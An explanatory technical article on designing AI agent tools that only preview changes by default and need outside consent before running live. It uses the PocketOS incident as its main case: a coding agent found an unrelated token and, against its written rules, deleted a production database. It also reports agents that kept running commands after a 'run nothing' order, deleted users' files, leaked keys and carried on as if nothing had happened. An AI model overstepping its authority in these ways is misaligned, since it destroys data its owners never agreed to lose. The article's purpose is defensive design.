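# Dry-run by default and explicit consent to execute in AI agent pipelines

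## What a dry run is, and why the default matters for agents

Dry-run by default is a design rule for the software tools that AI agents operate. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, and some of those calls delete data, send messages or spend money. Under this rule, a tool only reports what a call would change, unless the caller explicitly orders it to execute. In a stricter version, that order has no effect without permission from someone other than the agent. Programmers have had such previews for decades, but the older ones rely on a person to ask for them. An accident at a small software company in 2026 shows why it is unwise to rely on an agent to ask.

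### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

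According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had told it to delete anything. It looked for an API token (a string of characters that lets a program act on an account at an outside service) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the request deleted a volume, a unit of disk storage, that held production data. The backups were apparently deleted with it. Crane says it took nine seconds.

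Press accounts differ on what the agent was supposed to be doing. Skye Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using it "against live infrastructure" and not strictly in a test environment. Crane was there and is the better witness. The two versions can be reconciled, since the task belonged to the test environment but the token gave access to the live one.

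Railway confirms the core of the story in a company post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab shows the same command and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a workspace or a single project. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Crane also believed that his newest surviving backup was three months old. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen.

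Railway turned out to be right about the backups. Crane had waited more than 30 hours without an answer, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting him, and Crane said the same. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, which contradicts Techzine's report that some recent data was permanently lost. The deletion still did harm before the data was restored. On the Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

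Railway then changed its API, the interface through which programs send it commands, to delay deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them. Its dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects, had always worked this way. Railway knew about the gap, because an employee had explained it in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April. The employee said that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab shows the code for the delay, with the comment "Default to delayed deletion". Railway therefore had a safe default, but it protected only deletions made in the dashboard, which people mostly used, and the agent deleted through the API with a token.

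### How an agent acts

The model in an agent can act on a database only by producing text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives the arguments to run it with. A program around the model, the harness, receives the call, checks it against any rules it has, and passes it to a handler, the code that carries it out. The handler returns a result, the harness adds it to the model's input, and the model produces its next call. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* contrasts agents with chatbots, whose bad guesses end as wrong answers on a screen. An agent's bad guess can become a tool call that a handler runs.

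In the PocketOS case, the call was a shell command that sent a web request, so software could have stopped it in two places. Cursor's harness could have held the command back, but only by recognising a deletion in the arguments of a general-purpose program. Railway's server could have recognised the deletion more easily because it received the operation's name and the volume's identifier, but it lacked information about who had sent the request. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the request exactly as it would have treated one from a deployment script.

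A side effect is a change that a call makes outside its own return value. `volumeDelete` returns a short reply, and its side effect here was the loss of the volume. A live run is a call that produces its real side effects, and the agent did one without doing a dry run first. A dry run would have changed nothing and returned a preview, which is a report of what the live run would do. A useful preview could have been very short, listing only the volume's name, its environment (production), the service that depended on it and the backups that would be deleted with it.

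Consent is permission for a particular live run, given by someone with authority over what it changes. At PocketOS, that meant Crane or a colleague he trusted with the database. The token was not consent, because Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could delete anything. It let the agent delete the volume, but nobody had agreed to that deletion. Software usually treats a valid token as sufficient, which is reasonable when the token's holder is also the person whose consent is needed. Once an agent can pick up the token from a file, the holder may no longer be that person.

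### Previews that a person has to remember

The dry run is much older than agents. Stuart Feldman's *Make* (1978) described a program at Bell Laboratories that rebuilds large pieces of software from their parts. Early Unix versions of make already had an option, `-n`, that prints the commands without executing them. GNU make keeps the option under several names, including `--dry-run`, although its *Summary of Options* warns that some commands run anyway "in certain circumstances".

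The file-copying program rsync also has a `--dry-run` option. Another of its options, `--delete`, removes files at the destination that the source does not have. The manual warns that this can be dangerous and calls it a very good idea to try a dry run first. This is good advice, but rsync does not enforce it, so running the command with `--delete` and without `--dry-run` deletes the files.

PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, took the idea furthest with its `-WhatIf` option, which turns a command into a preview. Microsoft's *Supporting -Whatif, -Confirm, -Verbose* (2007) urged people who share scripts with side effects to support it. In *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, Kevin Marquette shows that a command to remove every file in a folder, run with `-WhatIf`, prints one line for each file and removes none. He also reports a flaw that he considers very dangerous. When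 a function in one script module calls a function in another, the `-WhatIf` setting does not carry over, so the second function can make real changes during what was meant to be a preview.

These previews happen only when somebody requests them. PowerShell users can reverse this by setting the variable `$WhatIfPreference` to true, which makes every command in the session preview, and some later command-line tools preview by default. An optional preview is tolerable for a person at a keyboard. In *Make a Simple Change to PowerShell to Prevent Accidents*, Ed Wilson recalls that he used to introduce `-WhatIf` to his classes at Microsoft by asking who had ever typed a command without knowing exactly what it would do. People who have done this have a reason to type the extra option.

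But an optional preview catches only the mistakes that the caller already suspects, and the PocketOS deletion does not seem to have been one of those. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. Crane calls this reply a confession, but the model generated it afterwards in answer to a question, so it may be a poor guide to what produced the command. Still, it fits the facts, and Abdelwahab reaches much the same diagnosis from Railway's side: an agent can be wrong about where testing ends and production begins, and can call a destructive operation without considering the business that depends on the data. An agent in that position has no reason to ask for a dry run, but a default preview would appear however confident the agent was.

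Speed is another reason to make dry runs the default. Nobody can supervise a nine-second deletion by watching it. In September 2026, Sead Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that another coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A stop button is little use at that rate, so the check has to come before the live run.

### A safe default and consent are separate things

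This practice combines two rules. The safe mode should be the default, so that a call with no further instruction produces a preview, and leaving the safe mode should require consent from outside the agent. A product can follow one rule without the other, and it matters which one it follows.

Setting `$WhatIfPreference` to true in a PowerShell session makes dry runs the default but doesn't require separate consent for a live run, because any caller can get one by adding `-WhatIf:$false` to the command. The equivalent for an agent is a tool with a `dry_run` setting that is true unless the model sets it to false. A default that the agent can override helps when the agent doesn't know what its call will do, but helps much less when the plan is bad and the preview describes its effects correctly. If the deletion at PocketOS had rested on a false assumption about the environment, a preview containing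 the word "production" would have given the model the correct information before any harm was done. The model might then have made a different call, or repeated the same one with `dry_run` set to false.

Prisma, a company that makes database software, offers an example of consent without a safe default. Prisma says that since version 6.15, its command-line tool has blocked the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a human explicitly consents. This check doesn't apply to agents the tool fails to detect. The person asked to consent gets a yes-or-no question and may have to work out the consequences alone. Prisma acknowledges that its older prompt gave weak protection, because after the warning that all data would be lost, a single keystroke was enough to go ahead and delete it.

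PowerShell also separates consent from preview. Its `-Confirm` option asks before each change, whether or not anyone has seen a preview, and authors can mark a function as high-impact so that it asks by default. But `-Confirm:$false` suppresses the question, and many scripts offer `-Force` for the same purpose. Whoever writes the command therefore decides whether anyone is asked. This is convenient when a person writes the command, but when an agent writes it, the question no longer ensures that a person has consented.

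Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. That is the right requirement, but one of his examples doesn't meet it. He suggests making the user type the volume's name, and an agent that can send a volume's identifier to an API can just as easily send its name. His other suggestions, approval by text message or email, would meet the requirement as long as the agent can't access the phone or mailbox.

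A dry run before the consent request lists a command's effects, which the approver would otherwise have to imagine. If harmless dry runs need no permission, people also get fewer permission prompts, which helps reduce approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts.

With Railway's 48-hour delay, the API still accepts a deletion without a preview or consent, but the customer has two days to reverse it. That would have been enough for PocketOS, because the loss was obvious within minutes. It would not help with an email or a payment that has already gone out. Another Railway feature, staged changes, comes closer to dry-run by default with explicit consent. It collects edits to a project and shows the difference they would make, but applies none of them until someone deploys. This is a safe default, but whether it also requires consent depends on whether the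 agent can trigger the deployment.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is neither

The agent deleted the volume despite PocketOS's written rules. In its reply to Crane, it quoted a rule against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them (git is the program most developers use to track versions of their code). It also quoted a rule against guessing, written in capitals and with an expletive. Crane says these match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules.

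An instruction of this kind is part of the model's input. It makes some calls less likely, but the harness still runs whatever call the model produces unless something else stops it. A safe default sits in the handler or the service behind it, so it applies after the model has produced the call, however the model interpreted its instructions. Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing", and Techzine reaches the same conclusion.

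The quoted rule is also weak because of its wording. Read literally, it covers git commands, and a deletion through Railway's API is not a git command. The agent's reply applied the rule to the deletion, which was correct by any sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but only after the volume was gone. Someone could write a longer rule, but they would have to foresee every route to a destructive result, including a token for web domains stored in an unrelated file. Code inside `volumeDelete` that previews by default only has to handle one operation, however the caller reaches it.

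Enforcement in code fails too. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed an order to run nothing, and the agent acknowledged it but kept executing commands. A Cursor employee put this down to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves. Engineers can reproduce such a bug, fix it and write a test that fails if it returns, but they have no comparable repair for a rule in the prompt. Better wording may make the model break the rule less often, but when the model does break it, the handler will still run the call.

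## Deciding which actions need a preview or consent

An agent that needed consent for every call would be of little use, because someone would have to sit beside it and answer. A coding agent can run hundreds of commands in a session, and many of them only read files. So whoever sets up an agent has to decide beforehand which handlers run immediately and which wait for a person. A study of coding agents and their users' files describes in some detail how this goes wrong.

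### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without prompts.) Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated impact. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

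They traced 168 of the 290 reports at least partly to the model, 218 to the harness and 105 to the user. These counts overlap because one report can have several causes. The model usually failed by doing something other than what the user wanted. One agent deleted files that it was supposed to archive, and another was told to delete only the files it had created but deleted all the project's code. In 147 reports a safeguard in the harness failed, and in 130 the harness's fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task. Users had mostly turned off approval prompts (80 reports) or approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effects (31).

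The harness has the highest count, but it counts as a cause whenever it fails to stop a model's mistake, and the total includes flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. The counts are therefore more useful for showing where a repair might have helped than for identifying the main cause.

The team also examined the consequences in the 207 incidents and attacks. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable: 23% were total losses and 17% partial ones. Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%. The 40% may overstate how often agents' mistakes are permanent, since people are probably more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute. Still, it gives little reason to assume that someone can always undo the damage. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

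### Five questions about each handler

No standard settles how to sort handlers, but five questions cover most of what went wrong in these reports and at PocketOS.

1. Does the call change state? A call that only reads can usually run without a gate, provided that its result can safely go into the model's input.
2. Can anyone undo the change, and who? The person who would bear the loss should be able to undo it, and soon enough to matter. Railway could restore PocketOS's volume but Crane could not, and his customers had no bookings in the meantime.
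3. Does it leave the system? Other people may act on a message before anyone retracts it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that an agent later withdraws. The withdrawal cancels the offer but not whatever the supplier did because of it.
4. How many objects does it touch? The same handler may delete one file or ten thousand, depending on its arguments. In 50 of the 290 reports the model understood the task but went beyond its scope.
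5. Who owns them? In 42% of the cases that Zhong's team examined for scope, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords and keys.

A call that changes nothing and discloses nothing can run freely. If the system can hold a call's change back, the harness should stage the change by keeping it in a separate layer until the owner accepts or discards it. If the change takes effect at once and the owner could not easily reverse it, or if it reaches outsiders, the handler should return a preview and wait for consent. The handler should refuse the call when nobody available has authority over the objects, or when a mistake would be permanent and the handler can't produce a useful preview.

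When the answers point to different treatments, the strictest should apply, and an unknown answer should count as a bad one. It makes sense to try staging before asking for consent, because staging can make a permanent change reversible. A staged deletion hasn't destroyed anything yet, so the agent can keep working and the owner can review all the changes together. A change to 4,000 files still deserves a closer look than a change to four. Owners can also relax the treatment of routine calls by giving standing permission, which is consent given once for a class of future actions.

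Trofimov and Novikov argue that actions can't be placed on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. Deletion is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but the data is still lost. A payment may be refundable without being idempotent. If the confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again, it pays the invoice twice. A handler that moves money therefore needs a way to recognise a repeated call, even if refunds are easy.

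### Eight calls, sorted

| Call | What decides it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read a source file in the project | It changes nothing, and the user gave the agent the project to read | Run freely |
| Edit one source file | The user owns the file, and the edit can wait for review | Stage |
| Save an email draft | Nothing leaves until someone sends it | Stage |
| Run a build command | Its effects depend on code that the user may never have read | Stage, with secrets out of reach |
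| Read a private key | It changes nothing, but nobody can take back a disclosure | Preview and ask |
| Push commits to a shared git branch | Colleagues and other programs may act on them | Preview and ask |
| Refund 200 customers | Money leaves, from many orders at once | Preview and ask |
| Delete a production volume during a task in the test environment | The task gives no authority over production | Refuse |

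An agent has to ask before it reads a secret, even though reading looks like the safest kind of call. A key that has entered the model's input can leave through any later call that sends data out, and leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations in the 290-report study. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at a Brazilian software company whose approval mode asks before edits and shell commands but allows all file reads, because reading can't modify anything. Asking about every read would be intolerable, but that approval mode leaves secrets exposed. The preview for reading a secret should name the file and leave out its contents.

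A build command turns source code into a working program, and often runs scripts that came with other people's code. Zhong's team gives the example of running `cargo build`, Rust's usual build command, in a project with a malicious component whose script reads the user's private key and changes their shell settings. The user would see nothing unusual in a request to approve `cargo build`, so asking adds little protection. It is better to run the build with its file changes held back and access to private keys blocked, then check what it did. If the harness can't do that, asking for approval is a weak fallback.

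Saving an email draft stages the email, and sending it commits the action. A draft handler belongs in this category only if it cannot send, so a tool that saves drafts but also accepts a delivery time counts as a sending tool, regardless of its name.

`git push` copies a developer's commits to a server that others use. The developer can later remove them from the server, but not from the machines of people who have already fetched them. Docker's *Permissions*, the manual page for a program that runs agents, gives `git push` as an example of a command to ask about. The risk also depends on what the agent did earlier. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. Each request is reasonable, but the file contains a private key,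 so publishing the project leaks it. The paper reports that this happened with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A useful preview of a push would therefore list the files about to become visible, including those from earlier steps.

The last row is the PocketOS case. The handler refuses by returning an error, which the agent reports. A person with authority over production can then delete the volume or set a new task that includes the deletion.

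### How six products draw the line

Zhong and colleagues compared the default safeguards of six coding harnesses. The two file-access columns cover only each harness's built-in file tools, because shell commands bypass the file-access rules. A sandbox limits which files a shell command can reach. "Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside.

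| Harness | Writing in the project | Files outside the project | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, deny writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Deny | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Deny | 122 | Optional |

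Half of these products ask before an agent edits project files, and half don't. Outside the project, they range from allowing everything to allowing nothing. Some of this variation must reflect taste, because the products do similar jobs for similar people. Someone who switches from Gemini CLI to Cursor loses the prompt before edits inside the project and the ban outside it, without having chosen either change.

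The reports describe failures under both permissive and strict rules. Where harnesses allowed all writes within the project, agents overwrote credential files and discarded work that the user had not committed to git. Cursor's delete protection was strict enough that one user turned it off so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A fixed rule for a whole project is too coarse for both cases. Staging would have suited them better, since it lets the clean-up go ahead and still lets the user reject the result.

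### Why the text of a command is a poor guide

Most of these harnesses sort shell commands by matching their text against a list of patterns. Zhong's team found such filters at fault in 52 reports, and longer lists are unlikely to solve the problem.

Many commands can have the same effect. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a short Python script from deleting the same files, and nobody can list every program that can delete files. At Zup, Pinto and colleagues found that blocking the file-deletion tool was pointless while the shell remained unrestricted, and concluded that a restriction has to cover every tool capable of the same effect.

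The same command can also have different effects, depending on its arguments, the folder it runs in and the contents of the files there. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell reads an unescaped `~` as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead.

A filter can still reduce the number of prompts if it only has to recognise harmless commands. Docker labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, then applies one of four modes. "Balanced" runs safe calls and asks about the rest, while "restricted", meant for unattended runs, denies the rest. All four modes treat destructive and unknown calls the same way, which is sensible because a dangerous command is then handled the same whether or not the filter recognises it as dangerous. A dangerous command that looks harmless still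 gets through, and Docker warns that its permissions help prevent accidents but are not a security boundary.

Rules about objects avoid much of this guesswork. If the operating system blocks access to a file, it makes no difference which command tried to open it. Railway's server could have protected the PocketOS volume in the same way.

### What tool annotations can settle

Many agents use tools that someone else wrote, and they usually connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server offers the tools, and the host, which is the application the user works in, passes the model's calls to them. A server's developer can attach four hints to each tool. The MCP project defines these hints in its Python reference as follows.

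| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

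The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. A host that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as destructive, unsafe to repeat and able to interact with outside systems. The changelog for the protocol's current revision of 28 July 2026 lists no change to the hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Whoever writes a server also writes its annotations, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a tool that is marked read-only but deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The project settled on calling every annotation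 a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the post, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

A false reassurance does more harm than a false warning, because it removes a prompt the user needed, while a false warning only adds an unnecessary one. A cautious host can therefore add a prompt in response to any server's hint, but should drop one only if it has independent reason to trust the server.

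Accurate hints also leave gaps. A tool that sends email deletes nothing, so its author can correctly set `destructiveHint` to false, even though a sent email can't be recalled. The only clue is `openWorldHint`, which marks tools that may interact with external entities. No hint covers how many objects a call affects or who owns them. And because hints describe a whole tool rather than a single call, a shell tool has the same annotations whether it lists a folder or erases it.

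Many server authors provide no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in its sample had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so a missing hint reflects the author's habits more than the tool's risk. Trofimov and Novikov, who examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the same registry, describe the hints as widely used but too coarse. The samples differ, but in both cases a host has too little information to sort calls by hints alone.

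Most hosts ignore the hints. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents. In a default setup, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call, and in 39 the destructive hint made no difference. Only Codex CLI used annotations to decide whether to ask for approval. For a tool that can make changes, it skips the prompt only if the annotations say the tool is non-destructive and doesn't interact with outside systems, so an accurately annotated email tool still triggers a prompt.

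The same team combined 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications among these hosts, and calculated that in 60.7% of the pairs the tool would run without any enforced human approval. If every host prompted unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall to 5.4%. Users would also see many more prompts. Among tools that an automatic screen wrongly flagged as destructive, the share that leads to a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. For the 5.4% figure, the team also assumes that servers are honest, and the screen missed most destructive tools. When the team added the missed tools for all 41 hosts, the share without approval was at least 10.6%. Even so, the cautious default would be a large improvement for a host that has no approval step today.

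### Declaring and enforcing effects outside the model

One response is to let tool authors declare more. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists draft proposals for trust and sensitivity labels and for checks before a call. It also raises the question of whether annotations should be able to change between calls, which would help with shell tools. Labels for sensitive data could also help a host notice dangerous combinations. The programmer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": an agent can read private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. An attacker's instructions in a web page or email could make such an agent send the data away. Searching a mailbox is much less risky if the agent cannot send anything. But these labels are still declarations, and the Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that a guarantee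 has to come from network controls or a sandbox.

Trofimov and Novikov want tools to offer a contract that other software can act on. In their example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, putting the trip over budget, and the agent can cancel the hotel but not the flight. If both tools offered a price quote, a dry run or a temporary hold, the agent could add up the cost before committing to either. Current MCP hints can't fully express any of the capabilities Trofimov and Novikov consider necessary. Providers would have to build most of them, and a client would still depend on the provider to honour the contract.

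Adam and colleagues propose working out a tool's effects from its code. In their example, a tool's description mentions only writing a file, but its code also sends usage data to a metrics service. An automatic analysis of the code would find both effects and summarize them for the client, which could then block the call. Analysis alone can't show which file a future call will write to, so relying on it would mean rejecting many harmless tools. The proposal therefore also uses small sandboxes inside the tool, which check each file path or network address when the call runs. The analysis verifies that the developer has put them in the right places. The client then doesn't have to trust the description, but developers have to add the sandboxes, and the client needs proof that the server is running the analyzed code. So far the team has tried a prototype on one real server.

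Zhong's group enforces its rules in a prototype filesystem, YoloFS, which stages changes and prompts the user before sensitive reads. This works for any command and needs no cooperation from the tool's author, which makes it the most practical of these approaches for an agent on a user's own machine. However, it covers only files. Once a sandbox on the user's machine has let a request through and a remote service has sent an email, neither the sandbox nor the filesystem can recall the email. With such a service, the client has to rely on a preview from the provider or ask the user for consent based on the call's arguments.

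## Building a handler that changes nothing until told to

Suppose a software company asks an agent to clear out customer accounts that nobody has used for two years. The deletion is permanent, it may affect thousands of accounts, and the data in them belongs to the customers, so the handler should return a preview and wait for consent. A programmer who wasn't thinking about agents might write it like this, in Python:

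```python
def delete_inactive_accounts(inactive_days=730):
    accounts = find_inactive(inactive_days)
    for account in accounts:
        delete_account(account.id)
    return {"deleted": len(accounts)}
```

The caller learns how many accounts matched only after the tool has deleted them. If some customers log in through a partner's website and the database doesn't record those logins, `find_inactive` will treat those customers as inactive, and the company will find out when they complain. To prevent this, the programmer has to decide what the tool does when someone calls it with no options.

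### Three designs for the plain call

The smallest change is to add an optional `--dry-run` flag and have the command still execute when called without it. The CLI Agent Spec, a community proposal for how command-line programs should behave when agents call them, gives an example in *Side Effects & Destructive Operations*. With the flag, a command that deletes a user's account returns the effect `would_delete`, the user's name, the number of related records (234) and a field marking the deletion as irreversible.

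Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes `execute_sql`, a tool that lets agents run any query in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, including one that drops a table or a whole dataset. Its `dryRun` field is optional and false by default. Google recommends a separate read-only tool where possible, but an agent that has to write data gets a tool that executes queries unless `dryRun` is set to true. The only dry-run statistic the reference names is the number of bytes the query would process, which helps estimate the bill but isn't enough to judge a deletion.

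Another design makes a command fail unless the caller confirms it. In CLI Agent Spec's *--confirm-destructive Flag*, a delete command without that flag changes nothing, lists what it would have affected, and returns the error `CONFIRMATION_REQUIRED` with exit code 2. (An exit code is the number a command returns when it finishes, and zero means success.) Arcjet, which sells security tools for web applications, uses a variant described in its *Designing a CLI for AI agents*. A command that would change a security rule returns exit code 4, a list of the changes, and the exact command to run if the user agrees. No other outcome has that code, so a program can distinguish a request for confirmation from a network failure.

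In the remaining design, a plain call succeeds and returns a preview, and the command runs live only with an option such as `--live`. CLI Agent Spec's *Safe-Default Execution Mode Absent* argues for this design with the example of a command that places a Bitcoin order. If `--dry-run` is optional, it warns, "its absence is a silent live run, not a safe default". The confirmation error also prevents a silent live run, but the agent has to catch a failure and try again. With a default preview, the agent gets an ordinary result that it can read before making a second call to commit.

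| Design | What a plain call does | If the caller forgets the option | What a program that reads only the exit code concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional `--dry-run` | Deletes the accounts | An unintended live run | The deletion succeeded, which is true |
| Confirmation error | Deletes nothing and lists the accounts in an error | One extra call | The deletion failed |
| Preview by default, with `--live` | Deletes nothing and lists the accounts in a normal result | One extra call | The deletion succeeded, which is false |

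The case against the optional flag is strong, because leaving it out can delete every account, but the case against the confirmation error is weaker. The spec cites no experiment showing that agents handle an error worse than a preview. The claim is plausible, though, because agents routinely treat errors as problems to fix, and this one includes the fix, "Pass --confirm-destructive to proceed". An agent can add the flag without considering the list of accounts. The spec also suggests elsewhere that the harness supply such flags automatically, and if the harness does that without asking anyone, the flag no longer protects anything.

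Previewing by default is a proposal, not an industry standard, and CLI Agent Spec's *Emerging AI-Native CLI Solutions & Patterns* acknowledges that the field has not converged on one. But some tools outside AI already work this way. cargo-release, which publishes packages written in the Rust language, used to publish when run without flags, and its maintainers recommended a `--dry-run` first. They later reversed the default, so it now only previews unless given `--execute`. GitHub's gh-ost, which alters large database tables, also requires `--execute` to make the real change.

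### The arithmetic of a forgotten flag

Suppose an agent means to preview 200 calls and has a 1% chance of omitting the optional dry-run flag on each one. If the omissions are independent, the chance of including the flag every time is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one unintended live run is about 87%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th call. To keep it below 1% over 200 calls, the agent could omit the flag only about once in 20,000 calls.

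The 1% is an assumption. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a test of how models cope with unfamiliar tools, counted a related mistake, leaving out a required parameter. It found an average of 8.7 such errors per task for GPT-5 at one difficulty level and 13.4 for MiniMax-M2 at a harder one. Those were unusually bad results, and GPT-5 is more than a year old. The counts also don't give a rate for leaving out optional flags. A tool normally rejects a call that lacks a required parameter, so the model can correct it, but it runs a call that lacks an optional flag because that call is valid.

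The slips may not be independent either, because an agent that forgets the flag once may keep forgetting it for the rest of the session. If the 200 calls fall into ten sessions of 20, and the agent forgets the flag throughout 1% of sessions, the chance of any unintended live run drops to about 10%, but each affected session contains 20 of them. The average is two per 200 calls whether or not the slips are independent.

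With the default reversed, an agent that mistakenly omits `--live` in 1% of its calls gets about two unwanted previews, and it can repeat those calls. The reversal doesn't stop an agent from adding `--live` when it shouldn't. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes a test called NoisyToolBench, in which models that lacked a required value tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking. This is a reason not to make the model choose between "preview" and "live" in every call, since it may choose wrongly. The CLI Agent Spec makes `--live` optional and false by default, so a model that omits it gets a preview.

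### Writing the handler

The account-deletion tool needs only a few more lines to follow this design:

```python
def delete_inactive_accounts(inactive_days=730, live=False):
    accounts = find_inactive(inactive_days)
    result = {
        "accounts": [{"id": a.id, "name": a.name} for a in accounts],
        "count": len(accounts),
        "reversible": False,
    }

    if live is not True:
        return {**result, "effect": "would_delete", "dry_run": True}

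    for account in accounts:
        delete_account(account.id)
    return {**result, "effect": "deleted", "dry_run": False}
```

A plain call now returns something like this:

```json
{
  "accounts": [
    {"id": 318, "name": "Harbour Dental"},
    {"id": 542, "name": "Lopez Tiling"},
    {"id": 977, "name": "Northside Choir"}
  ],
  "count": 3,
  "reversible": false,
  "effect": "would_delete",
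  "dry_run": true
}
```

The names let a person notice a customer who shouldn't be on the list. The count matters more with 4,000 accounts than with three, because a harness often shortens long results before the model reads them. Pixir's *Agent ergonomics* (2026), the design record of a small agent project, requires this shortening and a marker showing where it happened. Since the handler counts the accounts itself, the total stays correct even if the reader sees only the first 50 names. `reversible` is false because this company keeps no copy of a deleted account.

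`find_inactive` runs before the handler checks `live`, so the preview and the live run select accounts with the same code. If they used separate database queries, a colleague might later decide to spare customers with unpaid invoices but change only the preview's query. The preview would then list three accounts, someone would approve it, and the live run would delete those three along with every inactive customer who owes money. Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, part of a set of design principles for command-line tools, warns that "two divergent code paths will drift". The sample code in CLI Agent Spec's *Destructive Commands Default to Dry-Run Mode* also uses shared code, building the order and estimating the cost before it checks for `--live`, so a live run only adds the step of submitting the order. Even with shared code, the data can change between the two calls, so an account can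 reach the two-year cutoff after the preview.

The shared part must also have no side effects. If `find_inactive` sent each customer a warning email, every preview would send them too, much as PowerShell's `-WhatIf` could let real changes through.

The handler checks `if live is not True` so that it deletes only when it receives the exact value `True`. Any other value produces a preview. The more usual check, `if not live`, works as long as every caller sends a Boolean. But a model may send the string `"false"`, and Python treats any non-empty string as true, so the handler would delete.

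The open-source project discord-mcp, which lets agents manage Discord servers, applies the same rule to a setting called `MCP_DRY_RUN`. According to discord-mcp's *Confirmation*, only the exact text `false` turns dry runs off. An operator who types `0`, `no` or `fasle` still gets previews. This may annoy someone who expected `0` to work, but they can correct the setting.

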